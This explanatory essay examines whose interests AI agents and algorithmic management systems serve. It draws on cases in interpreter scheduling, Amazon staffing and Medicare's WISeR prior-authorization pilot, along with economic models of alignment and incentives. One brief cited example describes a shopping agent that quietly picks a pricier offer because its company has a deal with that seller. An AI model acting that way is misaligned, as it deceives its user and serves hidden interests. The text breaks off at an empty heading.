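# Who commissions AI agents and whose interests the agents serve

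## Buyers, operators, users and affected third parties

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as sending messages or making decisions, with limited supervision. Organisations buy agents, along with simpler decision software, to do work that managers, clerks and reviewers used to do, such as drawing up rotas, setting rents and judging whether an insurer should pay for a treatment. The workers, tenants and patients affected seldom choose the system or pay for it. Economists and lawyers have long asked whose interests a human agent serves, and computer scientists now ask the same about software.

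Yves Valerus interprets between Haitian Creole and English by phone and video for clients including hospitals and courts. In 2025 her employer, LanguageLine Solutions, switched to NiCE scheduling software, which forecasts demand and sets interpreters' hours to match. Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay*, that Valerus could have a normal schedule on a Thursday and find by the end of her shift that Friday had become unpaid "mandatory involuntary time off". Her income from LanguageLine fell 18% between 2024 and 2025.

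NiCE is the vendor, which sells the finished system. LanguageLine is both the buyer, which commissions and pays for it, and the operator, which configures and runs it. The users are whoever plans the rotas at LanguageLine, since they give the system requests and read its answers. There may also be a separate developer, which trains the underlying model, though Huo names none and NiCE may have trained its own. Valerus is an affected third party because the system changed her life, though she neither bought it nor instructs it. The patient on her next call is also an affected third party. Interpreters said that rest between calls had shrunk from a minute or two to 15 seconds, and one who has since quit said that you lose focus and start making mistakes.

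In newer products the developer and the vendor are often different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The table shows who typically fills each role for four people.

| Role | Managed worker | Tenant | Insured patient | Shopper with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
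| Developer | Vendor or language-model company | Often the vendor | Vendor or language-model company | Language-model company |
| Vendor | Scheduling-software company | Rent-pricing or screening company | Claims-review software company | Assistant company |
| Buyer | Employer | Landlord | Insurer | Shopping platform, or the shopper by subscription |
| Operator | Employer | Landlord, or a property manager it hires | Insurer, or a review company it hires | Assistant company or platform |
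| User | Shift planner | Leasing staff | Claims reviewer | The shopper |
| Affected third party | The worker | The tenant | The patient | Sellers and other shoppers |

The buyer and the operator are different parties when a landlord hires a management firm or an insurer hands its reviews to a contractor. The operator has its own aims, which may not match the buyer's.

The same patient can also be affected by an agent with a very different buyer. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents, one of which helps clinicians prepare and obtain insurance approvals. The patient is still a third party, but she and the clinician both want the approval, so she probably benefits.

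The shopper is the exception in the table because she is the user and can still lose. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, the legal duty to act in another person's best interest, free of undisclosed conflicts of interest. The shopper may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the model providers, advertisers and others whose interests such an assistant may serve.

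*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An agent is misaligned when it *disproportionately* favours one of them at another's expense. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) uses the same four parties and focuses on systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense. The scheme suits a personal assistant better than a workplace, because it has no separate category for the organisation that buys the system and counts Valerus only as part of "society".

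### Direct and social alignment

In economists' standard model of delegation, a principal, such as a shop owner, hands a task to an agent, such as a salaried manager, who has their own aims. The principal can only partly observe what the agent does, so she looks for rewards and penalties that bring the agent's conduct into line. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply this model to AI with one change, which is that whoever builds an AI system gives it its goals instead of bargaining with an agent that already has some. The principal may still misjudge what she wants or fail to convey it, or the system may turn a correctly conveyed goal into the wrong actions. The model assumes that we know who the principal is, and Korinek and Balwit complain that writers on AI alignment often don't say who that is.

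They separate two answers. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It has *social alignment* when it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects. (They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and acknowledge in a footnote that these could be different entities.)

In one example, Ted builds a résumé screener that he wants to be free of racial bias. He leaves race out of the training data, but the system uses proxies such as name, address and school and still produces biased hiring decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment because the system does not do what Ted wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and leaves it running after he finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarisation. The recommender does what Mark asked,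 but it fails socially because the polarisation harms people well beyond his company and his goal does not account for that harm.

Korinek and Balwit also give a version in which the polarisation dismays Mark, which makes the same software with the same effects a failure of direct alignment. The distinction shows who has a reason to fix the problem, even though society is equally polarised either way and Ted's rejected applicants are no better off for his good intentions. Ted and the dismayed Mark both want the problem fixed, and better engineering would help them. The contented Mark doesn't, and better engineering would give him more of what he already has, so pressure on him has to come from outside, through law, taxes or public disapproval.

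A harm like the polarisation is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision or transaction that caused it. Social alignment requires a system to count externalities, but not to eliminate them. A directly aligned system picks the option *x* that maximises the operator's own welfare, *u*₀(*x*). A system that weighs everyone equally picks the *x* that maximises *u*₀(*x*) + *u*₁(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*), where the other terms are the welfare of the other people affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cancelling a shift saves an employer $100 and leaves the interpreter $60 worse off, after subtracting the value of a free day from her lost pay. A scheduler that weighs everyone equally would cancel the shift, for a net gain of $40, but would keep it if her loss were $140. The directly aligned scheduler would cancel in both cases. A rule based only on the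 welfare of the worst-off person, which economists name after the philosopher John Rawls, would keep the shift in both cases, assuming that she is that person.

LanguageLine's interpreters had no part in buying the software, whatever they had agreed to about their hours. An economist might still count them as parties to the transaction, because they signed employment contracts and their wages may already include something for unpredictable hours. That argument is stronger where workers know what they are accepting and can easily leave. It is weaker at LanguageLine, where schedules changed for people already in the job and where, according to Huo, the code of conduct barred interpreters from working for other translation services even as their hours fell.

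How much her loss should count is harder to decide. Korinek and Balwit concede that no general method short of dictatorship turns the preferences of people who disagree into one coherent ranking of every option, a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. They settle for a partial ranking, in which society may agree that A is better than both B and C but have no settled view on B against C. A system is then socially aligned if it never makes a choice that society generally agrees is worse. Society agrees on little about work schedules, so the choices that affect an interpreter's Friday are mostly unranked. Some American states and cities have "Fair Workweek" laws that set minimum scheduling standards, but in most of those places the laws cover only retail workers, as Susan Lambert, an emeritus professor at the University of Chicago, told Huo.

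Even where the law is clear, people harmed by an agent may be unable to use it. The usual remedies for an externality are regulation beforehand and liability afterward, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that liability works only if a court can trace the harm to an actor. When an agent places a bad order, the cause may be spread across the web page it retrieved, the model that followed the page, the permission that let it buy, and the review cycle that let it do so again. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that in 30 of the agent materials it analysed, effects on third parties were evident, yet those people rarely got notice of the act or a way to challenge it. Whoever granted the agent permission had controls, but the person who needed a remedy was often someone else.

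### Three kinds of system

Scoring and pricing software produces a number, such as a risk score or a recommended rent, and a person or another program acts on it. Management software, such as NiCE's product, wholly or partly does a manager's tasks, such as scheduling, monitoring, rating or setting pay. Researchers call its use algorithmic management. Agents built on general-purpose language models take instructions in ordinary words and carry them out in several steps. A program that only returns a score is not an AI agent in the strict sense, but it is relevant here because its buyer chose what it should calculate and it has been in use long enough for there to be evidence of how it affects people.

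The software company Workforce.com sells a scheduling agent that managers can give instructions such as "Keep costs under $X". The agent reads staff availability, expected demand and the labour budget, builds the week's schedule, trims it if it runs over budget, and sends it to the manager for approval. On its product page, *AI Scheduling Agent*, the company advertises an 11% decrease in labour costs and a 5.2% increase in revenue per labour hour. It gives no figures for how steady the workers' hours are or what they take home, which is unsurprising because the manager's firm is the customer. Workers' interests are represented by their stated availability and by labour law. The company promises compliance in every schedule, but explains further down the page that the agent applies whatever compliance rules the customer's account contains, so the legal protection is weaker than it first looks.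 For *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025) interviewed 38 regulators, defence attorneys, worker advocates, managers and workers about this sort of software. They found institutional obstacles to writing scheduling law into code, and that how people use the software in practice affects whether it helps an employer comply.

Most evidence about real tenants, patients and workers concerns scoring, pricing and management software, while most laboratory evidence concerns language-model agents. Researchers can place an agent in an invented company and change its instructions one at a time. Employers are unlikely to allow this with a real payroll.

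The limited evidence on language-model agents in use comes largely from the people who build them. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. When asked why they had built an agent, 80% of practitioners cited higher productivity, 72% cited fewer hours of human work and 12% cited reducing risk. The main users were the organisation's own employees for 52% of the systems and outside customers for 40%. These figures describe buyers and users, but the researchers did not question third parties. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index, and report that most developers share little about effects on society. Their index also excludes products that a company uses only internally and agents built for a single field, so a rota agent or a claims agent would not appear in it.

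Applying findings about rent-pricing software to language models takes some care. The buyer's goal shapes both, but a language model sometimes refuses an instruction, which a pricing formula cannot do, and developers publish rules on what an operator may have a model do to its users.

### The comparison with a human

It is reasonable for a system to serve its buyer, just as a human manager serves an employer. The open questions are when serving the buyer harms other people, and how much, compared with what a human in the same job would have done. That human would not be neutral either, because she would have the same budget and the same boss.

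By this standard, the LanguageLine case is only suggestive. The company told Huo that it had to adjust schedules to "lower-than-expected volumes", and a human planner facing the same slump would also have cut hours, so the software cannot explain the whole 18%. The fragmented schedules are stronger evidence of the software's effect. Workers said that LanguageLine had cut hours before, but that schedules became so fragmented only in 2025. One interpreter described seven hours off followed by an hour and a half of work in the evening. It seems unlikely that a person with a spreadsheet would divide hundreds of days that finely. Daniel Schneider, a project lead of Harvard's SHIFT project on hourly work, called the before-and-after comparison "super powerful", but the evidence would be stronger with a similar firm that met the slump without new software. LanguageLine also says that it is now calibrating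 the system to give staff more stability, which suggests that the instability came at least partly from settings that the operator controls.

*Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) summarises Business Insider's reporting that Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode a staffing system and found loopholes to add staff hours. The managers thought the software misread a fast-changing warehouse, and they feared for their own area's productivity. Kindness to the workers does not seem to have been the motive, but the managers' changes put more people on the floor than the software recommended. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that an internal planning document listed enforcing the recommendations as the ultimate goal for 2026. Amazon replied that it was testing the system in a small number of US warehouses,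 that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the document was an early one that did not describe the current system.

*Real-Time Work Schedule Adjustment Decisions*, an older study, compared computer methods with experienced service managers at revising a schedule as demand changed. The computer methods raised profit by more, but the study also found a trade-off between profit and keeping the schedule stable. If that holds generally, the workers' trouble may come from software serving the employer's interests better than a human manager does, because the manager's inefficiency partly protected them.

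Human discretion also harms people, and they are harder to count. Korinek and Balwit note that it was harder to tell whether lending decisions were unbiased when individual loan officers made them than it is with an algorithm. Software can look worse than the people it replaced simply because someone can test it. A fair comparison also needs records of the human decisions, which the employer or lender may never have kept.

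## Why vendors build for the party that pays

NiCE can sell scheduling software to LanguageLine but not to Yves Valerus, who has no rotas to plan. This would do her little harm if something else made LanguageLine treat her losses as its own. Wages, the threat of quitting, reputation and private bargains could each do this, but only under conditions that many workplaces don't meet.

### A choice between two schedules

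Suppose a buyer can choose among several designs for a system. Each design gives the buyer a payoff *B* and everyone else a combined payoff *T*, which is negative if they lose overall. The buyer picks the design with the highest *B*, while a society that weighs everyone equally would pick the one with the highest *B* + *T*. These two criteria correspond to the earlier distinction between direct and social alignment.

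A hypothetical employer with 500 workers has software that can fill the rota in two ways. The figures are invented and in thousands of dollars a year.

| Schedule | Employer (*B*) | Workers (*T*) | Total (*B* + *T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | 100 | −80 | 20 |
| Steady | 90 | −20 | 70 |

The employer picks the fragmented schedule because it gains 10, even if nobody at the firm wishes the workers harm. The workers lose 60, so the two sides together are 50 worse off.

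The conflict disappears when the steady schedule is also better for the employer. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes a randomised experiment in 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap. Nineteen stores introduced changes such as fixed shift times and the same shifts from week to week. Productivity rose by 5.1%, because sales rose and labour costs fell. Yet Gap said afterwards that it had not committed to such changes, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*. Saravanan Kesavan, a co-author of the study, thought managers had probably given the steadier shifts to their most experienced people, so newer staff may have gained less. A buyer picks the design it *believes* has the highest *B*, so it sometimes misses one that would be better for both itself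 and its workers.

### Pay, quitting and reputation

Pay is the most direct correction. If workers know what each schedule is like and can easily go elsewhere, the firm has to pay them 80 to accept the fragmented schedule and only 20 to accept the steady one. Its own payoff becomes 100 − 80 = 20 or 90 − 20 = 70, and it picks the steady schedule out of self-interest. Pay doesn't have to make up for all of the harm. If it makes up for a share *k*, the employer compares 100 − 80*k* with 90 − 20*k*, and the steady schedule wins once *k* is above one sixth. A labour market that works rather badly could still get this case right. (A tenant could be compensated in the same way, through a lower rent.)

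Pay may compensate workers even less for irregular schedules. For *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) ran a hiring drive for a national call centre and gave about 7,000 applicants a choice between a nine-to-five weekday job and an alternative, varying the pay gap at random. The average applicant would give up 20% of pay to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at short notice, and almost 40% would refuse such a job even for 25% more pay. But in national survey data from 2001 and 2004, people with irregular, changing schedules earned about 8% less than otherwise similar workers.

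Mas and Pallais acknowledge that this comparison is shaky, because people with irregular hours may differ in ways the survey missed. The gap shrinks to about 3% within industries, and to roughly zero for hourly workers within industries. Still, there is no sign of a premium near 20%. The applicants also disliked evening and weekend work more than unpredictability, so the 20% reflects more than short notice.

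One reason may be that a wage only has to attract the last person the firm needs. If enough applicants don't mind working evenings, the wage reflects their tastes, and colleagues who mind a great deal get the same pay. About a quarter of the applicants also paid little attention to the job descriptions, and someone who hasn't noticed a schedule won't ask for more money to work it.

Workers who dislike their schedule can also leave. The economist Milton Friedman argued that other employers protect a worker from coercion by her own, but this protection is only partial. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* (Naidu and Dube, 2024) estimates that if a firm cut wages by 10%, perhaps 20 to 30% of its workers would be likely to leave, even in big cities in rich countries. If the protection were complete, the firm would eventually lose everyone. Economists call the employer's resulting power over wages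 monopsony. It arises where there are few employers, where looking for a job takes time and money, and where people have their own reasons to prefer a particular job, such as a short commute or colleagues they like. Quitting protects the workers in this example only if the extra departures would cost the employer more than the wage cut saves.

An employer's power over wages also affects other working conditions. In experiments with Walmart employees, Naidu, Dube and a co-author found that workers valued predictable schedules and fair treatment, and valued such things more when their wages were higher. Their theory predicts that in this case an employer with that power will provide too little of them.

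Economists disagree about how much power employers have. *Monopsony power in the labor market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) reports that wages would typically rise by 15 to 50% without it. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, objects that such estimates often imply implausibly large profit margins, though he thinks richer models may resolve the problem. He also explains why paying workers less than they produce is not necessarily inefficient. The top of the 15 to 50% range is somewhat doubtful, but a firm needs less power than that to keep its staff despite a bad rota. Employers' power also varies with the economy. When low-wage workers were scarce after the pandemic, they became much more willing to leave firms that paid badly. *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law* (Naidu and Posner, 2020) argues that stronger competition law would only partly help, because much of employers' power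 comes from ordinary frictions that exist even where no firm dominates.

Moving costs also discourage tenants from leaving their landlords. A tenant facing a $1,800 move will put up with $100 a month of extra trouble for a year and a half before leaving is worth the expense. Many American patients get their insurance through an employer, so they can't easily switch insurers when a claim goes badly.

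Concern for reputation is a stronger check on companies with famous names. Starbucks announced in 2014 that it would end irregular scheduling, and Walmart began offering some workers fixed shifts in 2016. Legal scrutiny was growing at the time, so bad publicity may not have been the only reason. Reputation is a weaker check on a company like LanguageLine, whose customers are hospitals and courts. The patient who hears a tired interpreter didn't choose the company and may not know its name.

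### Bargaining when 500 people share the gain

If none of this works, the workers could pay the employer to change the schedule. They would gain 60 and the employer would lose 10, so any payment between those figures would leave both sides better off. Economists associate this reasoning with *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) and call the general result the Coase theorem. It holds that if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the arrangement with the highest total value, whoever starts with the legal right.

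Who starts with the legal right still determines who pays. If the law entitled the workers to the steady schedule, the employer would have to offer them at least 60 to give it up. The employer would gain only 10 from dropping the schedule, so the workers would keep it without paying anything.

Coase himself thought costless bargaining very unrealistic. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) calls it a "convenient fiction" that Coase used to expose errors in the economics of his day. In a real workplace, the workers have to know what the software is doing to them and find a manager with the authority to change it. They then have to agree on a price they can afford, write down what counts as "steady", and check afterwards that the employer is keeping its word.

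A deal is harder to reach when many people have to pay for it. The steady schedule is worth $60,000 a year to the 500 workers, or $120 each, and the employer needs $10,000, or $20 per worker, so every worker would gain if they split the payment. But everyone gets the steady schedule whether or not they contribute, so each worker does best if the others pay.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, analyse this as a two-stage game. People first decide separately whether to take part, and the participants then bargain at no cost. In the example, a group needs at least 84 members before the deal is worth its price to them, since 83 × $120 is $9,960 and 84 × $120 is $10,080. If exactly 84 join, each pays about $119 and gains 95 cents overall, while the other 416 workers each gain $120 without paying. No member wants to quit, because the deal would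 collapse without her. If an 85th worker joined, though, any member could leave and still get the steady schedule.

So the efficient outcome is possible, but it fails if an evening meeting is more than 95 cents' worth of trouble for each member. Dixit and Olson find that even very small transaction costs can undo the efficient result in their own model, and they conclude that some form of coercion may be needed. Compulsory dues are a familiar example.

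Volunteers who played the game for Hong and Lim (2016) cooperated somewhat more than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups, but still fell short of full efficiency. Unlike workers, they had no boss who might hold their choices against them. Stocker and Lehr think that AI agents may make transactions much cheaper, but even if a worker's agent negotiates for free, she can still leave her colleagues to pay.

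Coase accepted that government regulation might do better than bargaining when a harm such as smoke affects many people. He also warned that regulators are fallible, face political pressure and write general rules that don't fit every case. A scheduling law might ban a late change that a particular worker would have welcomed.

### How vendors win and keep customers

A vendor has even less reason than the employer to count *T*, since it doesn't have to recruit or retain the workers. If it sells only the steady schedule, its product is worth 90 to the employer, and a rival selling the fragmented one can charge up to 10 more. A product designer's concern for the workers doesn't change that, but anything that brings their losses into the buyer's *B* does. For example, once the law fines employers for late schedule changes, they have a reason to pay for a compliance feature.

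A public buyer ought to be the exception, because it answers to the residents its software affects. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2025) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities about how they buy AI. In one city, ten officials scored each proposal on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited the top three vendors to give live demonstrations. Cost mattered a great deal in all seven cities. Technical reviewers usually checked security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software, but they did not typically check whether the product's predictions were valid.

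Vendors did not volunteer the missing information. One official said the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" during the purchase of a chatbot. Sales staff shaped what officials believed the products could do. A good demonstration can show a buyer how quickly a system answers without showing what happens to the person the answer is about.

The cities also had to sign contracts before they could use vendors' paywalled products. They often did not renegotiate afterwards, and several officials regretted the terms once harms appeared. One city that couldn't reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed five support calls. A locked-in buyer has less influence over the vendor, and residents have even less because they depend on the buyer to complain for them.

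Three of the seven cities had changed how they bought AI, and officials were borrowing standard questions about training data and fairness from a coalition of local governments. A large buyer can make vendors compete on *T* by scoring them on it. The new questions don't cover every purchase, because a cheap subscription can fall below the price that triggers a formal review. Johnson and colleagues did not interview vendors or residents, and their sample leans towards large cities, so smaller cities may well ask fewer questions.

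### Which technologies get built

Over time, purchases also influence which products exist. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that the market produces too little AI that makes workers' skills more valuable and too much that replaces them. Part of the argument concerns rents. In economics, a worker earns a rent when her job pays more than she could get elsewhere.

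Suppose, again with invented figures, that she earns $70,000 and could earn $50,000 in another job, and a machine could do her work for $60,000. The employer buys the machine because it saves $10,000, even though she loses $20,000. The economy as a whole is $10,000 poorer, because the machine uses $60,000 of resources to free a worker whose time is worth $50,000 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo as evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn high rents, and that this reduces those workers' earnings. Managers in conflict with a union may also automate to depend less on its members.

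Developers follow the demand. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation, and start-ups that build on their platforms face similar pressures. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the pursuit of machines that exceed people at everything, an ideal that Acemoglu and Johnson criticised in 2023. They admit that no authoritative figures exist on how much AI investment goes into automation, so their claim about the overall direction rests on anecdote and informal judgement.

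In one of their examples, however, the buyer's tool also helped workers. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts speech to text and text to speech, so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. Those couriers had been getting more bad reviews than colleagues with similar experience, and the tool closed the gap. The platform, as the buyer, had good reason to want the deliveries to go well.

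Surveillance fits the model less well. *The labor market and corporate structure* (Acemoglu and Newman, 2002) describes a worker who chooses whether to make an effort that costs her *e*. If she slacks, the firm catches her with probability *q*, in which case it pays her nothing. She works only if the wage *w* satisfies *w* − *e* ≥ (1 − *q*)*w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *e*/*q*. Closer monitoring raises *q*, so the firm can pay her less.

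Say a worker's effort costs her $50 a day. If the firm has a 50% chance of catching her slacking, it has to pay her $100. If it spends another $15 a day on supervision and raises the chance to 62.5%, it can pay her $80. The firm gains $5 and she loses $20. She works as hard as before, so the extra supervision adds no output. Acemoglu and Newman conclude that firms spend too much on monitoring, and that laws or unions that push up wages can reduce it, though some jobs would be lost. Their international evidence is thin. The United States and Canada had more managers per worker than four other countries, but not all countries define a manager the same way.

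AI makes it cheaper to watch workers. If the extra supervision costs $1 instead of $15, the firm gains $19, the worker still loses $20, and the waste is only $1. Under a rule that maximises *B* + *T*, this supervision would count as only slightly harmful, because the rule takes no account of who ends up with the money. It would count as more harmful if *T* included the strain of being watched. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking surveillance to worse mental health, as well as reports of warehouse workers who skipped bathroom breaks to keep their jobs.

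The economist Joshua Gans finds the case for steering AI towards workers unconvincing. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he notes that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill can lower the pay of those who already have it. Teaching people to read did that too, and nobody calls it anti-worker. He wants advocates to identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution, before they ask governments to favour one kind of technology. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, adds that millions of business decisions shape how a technology affects jobs, and that no federal plan can steer them neatly.

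Gans is right that it's hard to predict whether a broad class of tools will help workers. The unpriced cost he asks for is easier to show in narrower cases. A rota that costs workers 60 to save their employer 10 imposes such a cost unless wages adjust, and so does supervision that only moves money between workers and their employer. These cases support rules about particular harms more than they support a general policy of picking good technologies.

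### What AI changes

Employers had these incentives long before AI, but they relied on people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse an order or quietly soften it. A shift planner who has to see the staff on Monday may choose the steady schedule and let the firm lose its 10. Amazon's warehouse managers could still override their staffing software. When the software sends out the schedule itself, fewer people can override it. A language model may refuse some orders. Experiments on delegation test whether people will ask a machine to be dishonest for them.

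Automation also makes small gains worth pursuing. Suppose splitting a shift saves the employer $3 and costs the interpreter $20. If rearranging the rota takes $5 of a planner's time, she leaves the shift alone. Software that can rearrange it for a cent will split the shift, and will do the same for every interpreter every day.

A program can also pursue the stated goal more precisely than a human planner. A planner compares a handful of rotas, while a program can compare millions and find the one that scores highest. This better search finds more ways for the buyer to gain by shifting costs to the people affected, as when interpreters absorb a fall in demand, but it also finds more changes that benefit both sides, as with the couriers' phone calls.

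Human discretion isn't reliably kind or competent. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved on a forecasting model when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but did worse than the model when swayed by pressure from others or their own incentives. A manager who can adjust a rota to help a worker can also give the good shifts to her friends. Software applies the same rule to everyone, so a company can correct it for every worker at once. An auditor can also run the program on a thousand invented workers who differ in only one respect, to test whether that difference affects the result.

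But the auditor needs access, and the buyer and vendor decide who gets it unless a law does. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied were adding contract terms that require vendors to let the city monitor and audit performance. They accepted the vendor's standard terms for tools bought below the price threshold.

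## Payment terms: AI review companies in US Medicare

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, is testing a contract that lets vendors earn money by turning down requests for treatment. Since January 2026, technology companies have reviewed doctors' requests to provide certain treatments in six states under these terms. By contrast, a city that subscribes to a chatbot pays the vendor the same price whatever the chatbot tells residents. The Medicare pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is scheduled to run until the end of 2031.

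Private insurers routinely use prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. So do the private plans known as Medicare Advantage, where patients have sued over an AI tool called nH Predict. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, had rarely required it. WISeR covers 13 kinds of treatment that the government considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, counts about 207,500 people in the six states who received such a treatment in 2024.

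The buyer is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Each company is both vendor and operator, its reviewers are the users, and patients and their doctors are affected third parties. CMS encourages the companies to use AI, but little is public about what their software does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records, and *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents roughly the first thousand pages. EFF still had important questions about the AI systems after receiving them. Some of the systems may only sort requests and suggest answers, and so would not be AI agents in the strict sense.

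### From request to appeal

Suppose a doctor in Texas wants to treat a patient's back pain with a procedure on the WISeR list. She sends the request and the medical records to Cohere Health, the review company for Texas, directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), Cohere first checks that the request is complete and falls within the pilot, and dismisses it if not. Its software and clinical staff then compare the records with Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

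An approval is valid for 120 days. Before Cohere refuses a request, one of its clinicians must confirm that it does not meet the criteria. CMS calls the refusal a "non-affirmation" because there is no claim to deny yet, but if the doctor goes ahead anyway, the contractor will reject her bill.

The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. She can't appeal yet, because Medicare's appeals process deals with claims. To appeal, she has to perform the procedure, bill for it and have the claim rejected. Someone therefore has to risk bearing the cost of the procedure before an appeal can start, and if the patient goes without it, there can be no appeal.

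The doctor could also treat the patient without asking first. The contractor would then hold her claim while Cohere reviewed it, and she would have 45 days to send the records. If Cohere decided against her, she would not be paid unless she won an appeal.

### What a denial pays

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a short public summary, names the parts of the payment rule without giving the rates. They are in the participant guide. For a qualifying denial, a company earns

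payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare pays in that state for a visit that includes the treatment, excluding the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the percentage of claims for the treatment that Medicare's contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts the discount because it doesn't want to pay for savings it was already getting. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how the company scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

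For a treatment with a benchmark of $5,000, a hypothetical 4% discount reduces the benchmark to $4,800. If the company doesn't approve the request, it gets a quarter of that, $1,200, or $1,080 with the lowest quality score. When it gets $1,200, Medicare keeps the other $3,800 of the avoided spending, assuming the patient doesn't get another treatment at Medicare's expense. If the company approves the request, it gets nothing, although it has still paid for the review.

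Actual prices vary widely. KFF puts the average Medicare payment in 2024 at $17,200 for stimulator services and $21,200 for skin substitutes. A company could earn up to $4,300 for denying a stimulator service, before the discount. Medicare has since cut its rate for most skin substitutes by about 90%, and the benchmark uses current rates, so denying one of those products now pays roughly a tenth of what it would have before the cut.

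The discount is a crude way to exclude savings that the old contractors would have achieved anyway. Suppose doctors make 100 requests for the $5,000 treatment and the old contractors would have denied four. A company that denies the same four earns $4,800, although Medicare has saved nothing new. If the company denies 16, it earns $19,200. The new savings are 12 × $5,000 = $60,000, so the company receives 32% of them instead of 25%.

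### What a company gains by refusing

The company loses its payment if a doctor gets the denial reversed, either by resubmitting within 120 days or by winning an appeal. Let *r* be the chance of a reversal and *C* the company's expected cost of handling resubmissions. In the example, denying a request is worth 1,200 × (1 − *r*) − *C* more to the company than approving it. The table shows this gain for three hypothetical values of *C*.

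| Chance of reversal | No extra cost | $100 extra cost | $300 extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,080 | $980 | $780 |
| 50% | $600 | $500 | $300 |
| 90% | $120 | $20 | −$180 |

Denying a treatment this expensive is profitable for a review company unless reversal is very likely and resubmissions are costly. The incentive to deny is much weaker for cheap treatments. With a benchmark of $500, a denial earns the company $120, and if resubmissions cost $100, it loses money once the chance of reversal exceeds one in six. Steroid injections, the pilot's most common treatment, cost less than implanted stimulators, so companies have the strongest incentive to deny treatment to the patients whose needs are most expensive.

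This calculation doesn't directly include the patient's medical need, which affects the company's income only if denials of unneeded care are harder to overturn than denials of needed care. CMS tells the companies to apply its coverage criteria and says it pays only for denials of requests that fail them. But the guide's list of conditions for payment doesn't include a separate check that the denial was correct, so a denial is payable if nobody overturns it.

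A contract like this can shape review software even if nobody programs it to refuse care. Every review system has settings, such as how complete the records must be before it recommends approval. If a company tries two settings and keeps the one that brings in more money, the payment rule becomes part of the system's objective. The system would then be directly aligned with the company, but only partly with CMS, which wants to avoid waste and keep patients healthy. Public accounts of WISeR do not show that any company has chosen its settings this way.

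Medicare's ordinary contractors have no such stake. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that CMS pays them based on the cost of their reviews. Another group of contractors earns a share of the overpayments it recovers, but it reviews claims only after the patient has been treated and Medicare has paid.

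A reasonable argument for paying by results is that a contractor that only recovers its costs has little reason to look hard for waste. According to an earlier GAO report, fewer than 1% of claims got a manual review under the old system. A share of the savings gives a company a reason to build better tools, and taxpayers owe it nothing if it finds no waste. But the share rewards a wrong denial as much as a right one, so safeguards against wrong denials matter a great deal.

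### The safeguards

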